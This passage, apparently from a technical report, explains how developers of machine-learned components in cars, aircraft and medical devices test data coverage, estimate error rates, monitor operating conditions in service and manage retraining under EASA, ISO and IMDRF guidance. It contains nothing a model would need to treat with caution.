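EASA tried to fill some of the gaps in aviation with a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. EASA (2024) used their first findings in Issue 02 of its concept paper, and the final summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, appeared in May 2024. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They tested methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs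 of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

No method the researchers tested could isolate even a few of those factors, so experts had to interpret every result. Methods applied to speech gave nothing useful. They still dismissed few methods and recommended combining them. A team would use the component ODD to specify the data before collection, then use the trained model's errors to find what was missing. Two years later, Stefani and colleagues still found no standard engineering method for showing that data cover an ODD.

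### Counting combinations

Coverage counts are the most concrete part of the job. Here is an invented set of attributes for the road-object detector.

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, overcast, light rain, heavy rain, fog | 5 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lights, night without | 4 |
| Road user | Pedestrian, cyclist, car, lorry | 4 |
| Distance | Near, middle, far | 3 |
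| Hidden part | None, less than half, more than half | 3 |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snowy | 3 |

The attributes give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations. Finding pictures of them all would be hard, particularly for combinations such as a half-hidden cyclist in fog on an unlit snowy road. Many software testers instead use pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. There are only 200 such pairs, and each picture covers 15 of them. A team needs at least 20 pictures, because weather and light alone form 20 pairs and each picture can show only one of those. A well-designed set needs few more.

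Pairwise coverage works well for ordinary software faults that depend on one or two settings. It can miss any problem that needs three. The following four tests cover every pair of values for weather, light and road user, if each has only two values:

| Weather | Light | Road user |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Night | Cyclist |
| Rain | Day | Pedestrian |
| Dry | Night | Pedestrian |
| Dry | Day | Cyclist |

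The tests include rain at night, pedestrians in rain and pedestrians at night, but not a pedestrian in rain at night. The full set of six attributes has 962 combinations of three values, so covering them takes more work than covering pairs but is still possible.

Teams should be slow to rule out a combination of conditions as impossible. Excluding rain on a dry road saves effort by removing 288 of the 2,160 combinations, but a road under a bridge can be dry in heavy rain, and the image may change suddenly when a car leaves the shelter of the bridge.

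Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure for making these reductions without losing dangerous cases:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping doesn't hide safety-relevant differences.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the link comes from physics or only from statistics.
3. Remove combinations that are provably impossible or not critical, and keep any doubtful ones.
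4. Divide each parameter into ranges, called bins, according to how critical it is.
5. Check that at least one tested scenario falls in every remaining combination of bins, and create new scenarios for the empty ones.

If a combination is merely improbable, the applicant may remove it only if the certification authority agrees. The researchers require 100% coverage of the remaining combinations.

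The procedure was applied to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. When the aircraft are only seconds from their closest approach, a large height difference can no longer turn into a conflict, so those combinations can be removed. Reductions like this cut the space by about 60%.

The number of conditions depends heavily on the bin widths. The researchers list 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for the vertical rate of each of the two aircraft and 60 for the time to closest approach, which multiply to about 6.1 million combinations. Their database had 1.97 million rows, so it could fill at most a third of them. They also list an adjusted version with a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical rate. This divides the total by 32 but no longer distinguishes whether that aircraft is climbing or descending. A reviewer who sees "100% coverage" should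 therefore ask for the bin widths.

Even with fine bins, coverage shows only that the team tried each combination. Stefani and colleagues compare this with ordinary software testing, where running a faulty line of code doesn't guarantee that the fault will show. The problem is worse for a learned component because it may handle one image in a bin correctly and fail on another.

### Weighting errors by exposure

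Suppose the road-object detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of encounters, and 4% in rain at night, which makes up the other 5%. Its overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%.

Rain at night contributes 0.2 percentage points of this, or about two thirds of all misses. If only 1% of the test encounters take place in rain at night, the test gives

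0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.139%,

which is less than half the real rate. Every label and every calculation in that test could be correct.

The remedy is to measure the miss rate under each condition and multiply each rate by that condition's real exposure. The test set can then have whatever mix of conditions is most informative. The next table compares two ways of choosing 10,000 independent encounters.

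| Test set | Encounters in rain at night | Expected misses there | Approximate 95% range for the miss rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches real use | 500 | 20 | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| Half ordinary, half rain at night | 5,000 | 200 | 3.5% to 4.6% |

Counting misses in the half-and-half set without weighting would give a rate of 2.05%, which is far too high. Weighting the two conditions by 95% and 5% brings the rate back to 0.295%, and the even split still gives a much better estimate for the condition that causes most of the misses.

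The weights also need evidence. The weight for rain at night should be the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in those conditions, which may differ from the share of driving time. People stay indoors when it rains, but those who go out may cross the road in a hurry. A fleet's driving logs would easily supply the share of time, but they would supply the share of encounters only if the detector itself detected the pedestrians.

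Exposure-weighted error also treats every miss alike. A pedestrian missed at 80 m may be detected in the next frame, but a miss at 15 m may not leave time to brake. Teams can account for this by counting only misses that last long enough to matter, or by setting a stricter error limit for nearby objects.

### How many tests are enough

A component that passes all n independent tests could still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 4,700 tests to make the same claim.

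| Failure rate to rule out | Independent tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Under the same rule, one picture per combination is weak evidence because a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of the 2,160 combinations would take 648,000 pictures with no failures.

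Few learned components score perfectly, so a medical manufacturer's test results will usually include some misses. If a sepsis alert misses 20 of 100 sepsis patients who take drugs that suppress the immune system, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that group is about 28%. At the 7% sepsis rate in the Michigan study of the Epic model, finding those 100 patients would take about 1,400 hospital stays by people on such drugs, which a large hospital might need years to record.

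All of these figures assume independent tests. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 300 pictures of a pedestrian in ten seconds, almost all with the same coat, street and light. If the detector finds the pedestrian in one picture, it will probably do so in the next. Ten such encounters give 3,000 pictures, but the upper bound is about 26% if each encounter counts as one test, rather than the 0.1% obtained by counting each picture.

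Statisticians often estimate the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of pictures per encounter and ρ measures how alike their errors are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 3,000 pictures, 300 per encounter and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 97. Even a weak resemblance uses up most of the data.

Repeated scans of one patient have the same problem, because the patient's anatomy, implants and illness stay the same. The problem also affects 24 hourly sepsis scores from one day. Patients at one hospital share a laboratory and a record system, so 5,000 patients from a single site provide only one test of how the sepsis alert performs at a new hospital.

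Dependence between the training and test sets causes a different error. Abbaspour and colleagues describe splitting consecutive video frames between the two sets as a common violation of independence under ISO/PAS 8800, because the model is then tested on images nearly identical to those it trained on. They also cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets in which the training and test data often come from the same places. When researchers separated the locations, the measured performance of map-drawing models dropped significantly. A team should therefore split its data by street, patient or hospital before splitting it by image.

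EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the component may perform in use than in development (objective LM-04). One well-known bound on the gap is

√[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how complex the family of models is. For d = 1 million, keeping the gap below 1% takes more than 120 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large models. In the MLEAP experiments, the selected bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones.

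A bound that uses only the test set has no complexity term, so the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the model's size. To estimate an error rate to within 1 percentage point, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a team needs about 38,000 independent test examples. EASA warns that the team may need a new test set if it changes the data or training after seeing the test results.

### From a system hazard to a miss rate per picture

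Aviation engineers start with a tolerable probability of failure for the whole system, while data scientists measure errors per picture. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a faulty alert has only minor effects, and its tolerable probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

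The derivation has four steps:

1. An earlier safety assessment of the system allows missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.
2. At the highest taxi speed, the system has time to analyze 12 pictures before it must raise the alert. It confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more.
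3. If each picture has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12.
4. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A network that misses one picture in ten can therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. The result depends on the rule for combining the pictures as well as on the network. A previous analysis of the same system required only five detections out of 12 and allowed the network to miss 19% of pictures. Under Pai's formula, that combination would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the limit.

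Pai also calculates a test size, using half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, or 0.012, as the margin for error. With this margin, the bound that uses only test data requires 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, as it was for the runway network whose errors all came from low sun. If glare hid the sign throughout one taxi run in ten, a network with no other errors would still meet the 10% requirement, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as its limit allows. Pai acknowledges that video frames aren't independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify them with realistic, dependent data.

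That reply works only if they verify the requirement for whole signs as well as the one for single pictures, and Pai lists both. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one sign in 5,000 is missed takes 15,000 independent taxi runs past a sign without a miss. This is much harder than collecting 26,393 pictures, because each run produces at least 12.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, the data arrive intact and nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. The analysis leaves out false alarms, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic. It also assumes a constant miss rate, so the calculation would have to be redone if the mix of airports or weather changed. Even with these limits, the method gives a reviewer something to check at every step, which a bare claim of "90% recall" does not.

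### Acceptance criteria and validation targets for cars

In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion is the level of risk that a carmaker considers reasonable, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of driving. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a particular event. The standard doesn't prescribe these values. A carmaker may, for example, argue that a new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one.

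A hypothetical criterion allows at most one serious injury per 10 million hours from unnecessary hard braking, which happens when the road-object detector reports something that isn't there. Testing for injuries directly would take 30 million hours. If another car is close behind in 10% of these braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause serious injury, then one braking event in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. The criterion therefore allows one unnecessary braking event per 1,000 hours, and the validation target falls to 3,000 hours without an event.

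The reduction in required hours comes entirely from the three percentages. If half of the following drivers fail to avoid a collision, instead of one in ten, the target rises to 15,000 hours. The conditions during those hours must also match the driving ODD. Three thousand hours on dry motorways in summer provide no evidence about winter, when following drivers need longer to stop.

The same calculation is of little help with missed pedestrians. If half of the misses that lasted long enough to matter led to a serious injury, the criterion would still require 15 million hours.

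### When testing alone cannot reach the target

The limit for catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying without a break. If the developer then retrained the network, the count would start again unless they had a good argument that the old results still applied. Simulation can supply more hours, but the team would have to show that simulated conditions are close enough to real ones, which is hardest for the rarest conditions.

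The usual reply is that no single component has to meet the system's target. Pai's sign detector has an easy target because the pilot remains the main protection. Pai also chose a single-channel design as the worst case, because a redundant design would allow each part a higher failure rate.

Redundancy can greatly lower the calculated miss rate. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. A team can show the 1-in-10,000 rate with 30,000 tests per sensor without a miss, but testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

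EASA therefore expects applicants to check that items they rely on as independent have uncorrelated errors. If the radar also fails in 1% of the cases that the camera misses, the pair misses one obstacle in a million, a hundred times more than the first calculation gave. To show that the radar fails in no more than 1% of camera misses, the team needs 300 camera misses with no radar failures. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take about 3 million encounters, as many as the team would need to test the pair directly for one miss in a million.

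If the team knows when the camera fails, it can do better by testing in those conditions. If the camera misses 10% of obstacles in low sun, 3,000 encounters in low sun should produce about 300 misses, which is a feasible test programme. The team can take the list of conditions from the analysis of triggering conditions it has already done. But the result applies only to the conditions on that list. Good radar results in low sun don't rule out both sensors failing on a night when wet snow covers them.

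## Detecting departures from the stated conditions in service

Developers test a product in the conditions they list, but in service it also encounters conditions they excluded or never thought of. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a system's assurance after release depends on whether it still operates within its scope, works well and has acceptable risks.

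Someone or something has to notice when the system has left its stated conditions. The system then has to respond safely, sometimes within seconds. Over the following months, the developer has to use service records to revise the analysis, and perhaps the product.

### What a monitor can notice

The simplest runtime monitor compares named parameters with their limits. A car can check its speed, a runway system can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and its own location, and a sepsis alert can read the patient's age. When the monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can see which parameter is outside its limits.

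Such a monitor misses any condition that nobody listed, and it can be wrong about the listed ones if its measurements are inaccurate. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, the car may locate itself on a motorway when it is actually on a similar road nearby.

An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data. For an image, a network typically produces a short list of numbers describing its content, and the detector measures how far these are from the numbers for the training images. The detector does not need a list of conditions, so it may react to a landslide on the road or an unfamiliar scanner. EASA considers boundary checks relatively simple for inputs with few parameters but much harder for images, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector.

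However, an unusual-input detector can miss departures from the domain and raise alarms inside it. If a team trained its road-object detector on night pictures even though the driving ODD excludes night, the unusual-input detector would raise no alarm after dark. It might raise one for a van with a strange paint scheme, which the road-object detector handles well. Some dangerous inputs also look ordinary, such as a normal lactate value that is six hours old. ADIMA's second network, for example, accepted an unfamiliar green LED.

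Neither type of monitor checks whether the component's answer is right. EASA therefore also asks for monitoring of the outputs and of the component's confidence in them. Confidence is weak evidence on its own, as ADIMA's overconfident classifier showed. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications while it runs. One such rule might be that a pedestrian cannot vanish between two pictures taken 0.1 seconds apart. FAME can catch errors on familiar inputs, but only if someone has written a suitable rule.

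EASA expects the system to monitor the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. Every runway approach might be within the limits, but if most now take place with the sun barely above the minimum elevation, the error rate measured in testing no longer applies. A monitor that checks each input separately can't detect this shift.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 comes from outside the stated conditions. A monitor detects 95% of these departures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it produces the following results:

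| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the stated conditions | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the stated conditions | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are true, or about 4.5%. In general, the share of true alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of inputs that are departures, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. To make half the alarms true, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. The share also depends on where the product operates. If 1 input in 10 were a departure, as might happen on a foggy coast, the same monitor's alarms would be true 84% of the time.

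Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Suppose a car stops at every alarm, and one stop in 10,000 injures someone. The 2,093 stops would then cause about 0.2 injuries. If one in 100 undetected departures injures someone, the 95 true alarms prevent about 0.95 injuries, so the monitor makes the car safer. If the rate is only one in 1,000, the true alarms prevent about 0.1 injuries, and the car would be safer without the monitor.

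A team can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several in a row before the system responds. At ten images per second, waiting for five consecutive alarms delays the response by about half a second, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres. The rule doesn't help much if a shadow or a dirty lens causes false alarms for minutes at a time.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

The systems discussed earlier provide little evidence of how well departures can be detected. Tesla's analysis of its updated visibility check gives no detection rate, because it leaves out the drives on which the check worked. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their kernel domain as a monitor, but allowing 10% wrong exclusions, as they do, would produce five times as many false alarms as in the example above. EASA expects good practice to emerge from experience in service, so applicants can't yet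 adopt a proven method.

A developer therefore has to measure how well its own monitor works. It can test an unusual-input detector by leaving a whole condition, such as snow, out of the training data and then measuring how often the detector flags snowy images. The team should repeat this for several conditions and report each result separately, since a detector that catches nearly all snow may miss a subtle fault in the camera's colour. By the 3/n rule, the monitor must catch all of 60 independent departures of one type to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. It must complete 3,000 normal drives without a false alarm to show that it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of such drives.

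The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues propose for a driving ODD monitor can conflict. They call for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The monitor calculates its score at least five times per second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow at least 1,800 wrong scores. The limit of one false classification makes sense only if it applies to whole episodes rather than individual scores, and the requirement doesn't specify which.

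### Responding without causing a new hazard

Each sector has its own usual responses, and all of them can be dangerous at the wrong moment.

| Sector | Response | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Ask the driver to take over | The driver is distracted, or danger is only seconds away |
| Cars | Minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping | Fast traffic follows, or fog hides the stopped car |
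| Aviation | Return the task to the crew | The aircraft is low and the crew can't see the runway |
| Aviation | Switch to a conventional function | That function uses the same faulty sensor |
| Medical devices | Withhold the output | Staff take silence as a sign that the patient is well |
| Medical devices | Alert a clinician | Alerts are so frequent that staff ignore them |

In the Qualcomm example, the car alerts the driver and begins a controlled deceleration within 100 milliseconds if the monitor's confidence falls below 0.80. Under another rule, it slows to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. A lorry travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway would approach the slowed car at 22 metres per second and close a 100-metre gap in less than five seconds. Abbaspour and colleagues present their figures as a proof of concept, and a team building a real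 system would need to choose a response that suits the road.

They also suggest raising the confidence threshold, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, if tests show too much risk. A higher threshold catches more departures but causes more unnecessary slowing. The team should count injuries from that slowing together with all other injuries, or it could keep raising the threshold and make the car less safe.

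If an input is outside the component ODD but the aircraft is still inside the operational domain, EASA says the component should continue to deliver its intended behaviour by other means. For example, a runway system with a dirty camera might use satellite positioning. If the aircraft has left the operational domain, the system can't perform its intended function, and EASA expects monitoring, alerts and crew procedures to keep the operation safe.

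An airliner descends at about 4 metres per second on a normal approach, so at a height of 60 metres the crew has about 15 seconds before touchdown. If the guidance disappears in low cloud, they may have to abandon the landing at once. The monitor should therefore check for doubtful conditions well before the aircraft reaches that height.

The usual fallback for medical devices is the judgement of staff. In its draft framework N93, IMDRF lists alert fatigue and the loss of clinical knowledge through long reliance on a device among the risks. It warns that such risks may develop over time and not appear in testing or early use. A ward that could manage without its sepsis alert in the first month may be unable to do so three years later. The hospital could check for this with occasional exercises in which nurses assess patients without the alert.

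### Slow drift

Some departures, such as the changes in patients, input data and clinical practice that IMDRF calls drift, happen too gradually to trigger an alarm. EASA asks applicants to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before release so that they can later check whether their design assumptions still hold.

Choosing a threshold for investigation means balancing unnecessary investigations against slow detection. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 sepsis cases per quarter, an alert normally misses 30% of them, and the manufacturer investigates if it misses 40 or more in a quarter. With the miss rate unchanged, this would happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the true miss rate rises to 40%, the rule has only about an even chance of detecting the change in the first quarter, during which the alert misses about ten more patients than before.

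Combining ten such hospitals gives 1,000 cases per quarter and allows a much tighter limit of 33%. If the miss rate rises to 40% everywhere, the manufacturer will almost certainly notice. But if it rises at only one hospital, the combined rate is 31%, and the chance of crossing the limit is about one in ten. IMDRF recommends tracking performance by site and patient group as well as overall, where feasible.

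This method also requires finding out which patients had sepsis, which may take weeks. Input data can give earlier signs, such as a sudden increase in missing lactate values, though not every input change reduces accuracy. IMDRF also suggests investigating cases where clinicians frequently override a device that seems to be working as expected. A comparable sign for cars would be drivers braking hard when the detector reports an empty road.

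### What the documents require after release

The documents agree on the general process, but they start from different traditions.

| Document | Before release | In service | After a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Choose data to record; set metrics and thresholds | Check design assumptions, including the component ODD | Find the cause and correct it |
| ISO 21448 | Plan field monitoring | Look for hazards and triggering conditions unknown at release | Reassess the risk; fix or restrict the system |
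| ISO/PAS 8800 | Define monitoring processes and responses | Monitor the AI system and manage its risks | Re-approve a modified AI system before release |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Put retraining triggers, rollback criteria and the frequency of drift checks in the risk plan | Monitor performance where it matters for safety | Improve the concept, retrain or use continuous learning |
| IMDRF N93 (draft) | Build in logging; define performance indicators and triggers | Track drift, incidents and use | Investigate, recalibrate, retrain or return to an earlier version |

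EASA gives the most specific guidance on records. It distinguishes data the airline uses to manage safety, data the applicant uses to check the design, and data for accident investigators. Only the investigators' data needs crash-protected storage on board. Records for safety monitoring should be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during any deviation and, where possible, before it.

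A camera that records ten uncompressed colour pictures per second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, produces about 220 gigabytes of data an hour. A developer may therefore store only the pictures around each alarm, but this leaves out every departure that the monitor missed. Also storing a random sample of pictures from ordinary operation would give the team a chance to find those departures.

EASA's objectives add to existing duties. Manufacturers of aircraft and their equipment must already collect and investigate reports of problems and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. EASA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a correction compulsory. EASA also suggests updating the original safety assessment with data from service to see whether safety margins have shrunk.

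In cars, ISO 21448 treats field monitoring as a way to find scenarios that were unknown at release, including ones that didn't exist then, such as a new type of vehicle. For learned components, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers using ISO/PAS 8800 may have to adjust the safety requirements during operation. ISO also includes dataset maintenance in the life cycle, so a newly discovered condition should lead to new data requirements as well as a software fix. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists "continuous learning and adaptation" among the activities in ISO/PAS 8800. The document requires that a modified AI system be re-approved before it goes back into operation, so cars may not change their own behaviour on the road without review.

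Clause 10 of ISO/TS 24971-2 separates concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning because each has different implications for risk. NSF considers this clause and the one on the risk management plan the most demanding in practice. The plan should track versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data. Without those records, a manufacturer that wants to return to an earlier model may not know which test results apply to it.

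N93 gives the most detail about who does the monitoring. The manufacturer is legally required to monitor its device, but often depends on the hospital to collect the data. IMDRF recommends logging inputs, outputs, model versions and user interactions, where local law allows. It also says manufacturers should be able to tell a fault in the model from one in the surrounding software. For example, a sepsis alert could stop sounding because the patients have changed or because a field in the record system was renamed, and retraining would be the wrong remedy for a renamed field.

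ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes generative AI, which N93 covers only in part. IMDRF suggests recording prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, to find out whether people are using a generative AI device for purposes the manufacturer did not intend. FDA (2026) sought views on monitoring these devices after release in a discussion paper published in August 2026. The agency's broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices through their life cycle has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

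### Planning changes in advance

Retraining can correct drift, but a significant change to a medical device may require a new application to the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer can avoid this for some changes with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews as part of the original application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

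- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is non-binding and covers all three main US routes to market for devices. A 2022 law gave the FDA the authority to accept these plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes the methods part of the plan, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, but it discusses the December 2024 version of the guidance, which the August 2025 version replaced.

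For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model once a year on data from more hospitals, with the same inputs and types of patient. It would specify how the team selects the data and keeps the test set separate. It could also require the manufacturer to keep using the old model instead of releasing the new one if the miss rate rises by more than 2 percentage points in any listed patient group.

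A plan gives much less freedom to widen the conditions of use. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the FDA's guidance on AI largely follows its draft for other devices, which says a plan should generally not modify the intended use or the indications for use. One possible exception is a change that lets some devices work with an additional device or component. Another, for the highest-risk devices, is a change that specifies a subgroup of patients within a population the indications already cover. The sepsis alert's intended use excludes transplant recipients, so adding them would almost certainly require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the FDA provides a flowchart and example scenarios to help with such decisions.

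Other countries may follow a similar approach. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90, 2026) covers medical software in general and, according to Medmarc, assumes that the original intended use stays the same. Manufacturers could also use such plans to adapt a model to an individual hospital, which N93 calls localisation. Localisation creates many versions of one product, so a safety problem at one hospital may not exist at another.

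### What a change obliges the developer to repeat

Widening the domain and retraining the model affect different parts of the earlier work. The table compares the two changes, each made without the other.

| Work | Wider domain | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Repeat for the new conditions | Check that its assumptions about errors still hold |
| Component's input conditions | Derive new limits | Check whether the old limits still suit the model |
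| Data | Collect the new conditions, also in combination with old ones | Verify all new training data |
| Tests | Test the new conditions and the new boundary | Test every condition again |
| Overall error rate | Recalculate, because exposure has changed | Recalculate, because error rates have changed |
| Runtime monitor | Change the limits and retest | Refit any detector that uses the old training data or model |
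| Approval | Usually a new application | Check whether an approved plan covers the change |

A retrained model must be tested in every condition because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. The road-object detector, for example, misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of exposure, and 4% in rain at night, which makes up the other 5%. After retraining, it misses 0.05% in ordinary conditions but 5% in rain at night. The overall miss rate rises only from 0.295% to 0.298%, although the car has become more dangerous in rain at night.

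Teams can easily forget to update the detector for unusual inputs when they change a model's training data. If a team adds snowy images but keeps the old detector, the car may still stop whenever it snows. Refitting the detector to the new data stops snow from triggering it, so if the car's operational design domain (ODD) still excludes snow, the car needs a separate check for snow.

Retraining on data collected in service can also introduce errors. Suppose the sepsis alert sounds early, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never becomes ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. In the record, the alert then looks like a false alarm. A model trained on many such records would learn not to flag the patients whom the alert had helped most. Before retraining, clinicians need to review cases in which treatment followed an alert, and the manufacturer should keep some test data from before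 the hospital began using the product.

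## What the three sectors require and where they say little

An assessor reviewing an operating-condition analysis has to distinguish work the developer left out from work that nobody has defined. The table compares the sectors on eight questions. "Required" means a developer cannot claim to follow the document without doing the work. EASA's numbered objectives count as "required". Its suggestions for meeting them count as "advised", as do other guidance and explanatory annexes. "Silent" means none of the sector's main documents answers the question.

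| Question | Cars | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Must the developer list conditions? | Required: ISO 26262-3, clause 6; ISO 21448, clause 5 | Required: EASA CO-04 | Required: ISO 14971, 5.2 and 5.3; IEC 62366-1, 5.1 |
| 2. Is there a taxonomy? | Required: ISO 34503, from clause 8 | Silent | Advised: IMDRF N81, 15 features |
| 3. Must the developer state dependencies? | Advised: ISO 34503, rules for written statements | Advised: EASA, guidance on CO-04 and DA-03 | Silent |
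| 4. Must the developer look for conditions that defeat the component? | Required: ISO 21448, clause 7 | Advised: EASA, guidance on safety assessment (SA-01) | Advised: ISO/TS 24971-2, Annex C |
| 5. Must the developer refine system conditions into component inputs? | Required: ISO/PAS 8800, 9.5.3 | Required: EASA DA-03 | Silent |
| 6. Is there a test of completeness? | Silent | Required: expert review (EASA DA-07), with no pass mark | Silent |
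| 7. Are there numerical thresholds? | Silent: carmakers set their own (ISO 21448, clause 6) | Advised for whole-system failures (guidance on CS 25.1309); silent for the component | Silent: manufacturers set their own (ISO 14971, 4.4) |
| 8. Must the developer include human users? | Required: ISO 26262-3, clause 6; ISO 21448, clauses 6 and 7 | Required: EASA CO-01 | Required: IEC 62366-1, 5.1; ISO 14971, 5.2 |

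Some of these marks overstate what the sector requires. A carmaker can follow ISO 21448 without using ISO 34503, so the taxonomy is mandatory only for those who choose to adopt ISO 34503. In medicine, clause 5.4 of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for hazards in normal use, but it applies to the device as a whole. A manufacturer could satisfy it without examining what makes the model inside the device fail.

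### Gaps that newer documents have filled

A newer document may require an analysis that the sector's base standard doesn't, as ISO 21448 does for cars. Developers then can't justify omitting the analysis by citing the base standard, as they sometimes do. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 covered only Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, but ISO (2022) extended it to every level and added a clause on the period after release. The developer of a Level 3 feature can therefore no longer argue that the method doesn't cover it.

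In aviation, EASA filled a similar gap with the component ODD. The gap in medical standards is only partly filled, because ISO/TS 24971-2 and N81 contain questions that a manufacturer may decline to answer.

The newer documents still have one limitation of the older ones. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles that a human supervises. One of their examples is a robotaxi that obstructs emergency crews. Its detector may recognize the fire engine correctly, so a search for conditions that cause the detector to fail would not find this problem.

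### When a list is complete

Nobody can list every operating condition on a city street. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* and ask for validation instead. Reviewers with different kinds of experience examine the operational domain and its scenarios, and the team compares the scenarios with field data. SACE, which comes from the University of York and covers whole systems in any sector, gives no rule for when to stop validating.

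Testing the finished product won't recover a missing list of operating conditions. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles, concludes that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's complete operational design domain (ODD) by testing, so manufacturers must describe it in enough detail themselves. Clause 7.6 of the medical standard, on "completeness of risk control", only requires the manufacturer to check that it has dealt with the hazardous situations it has already identified.

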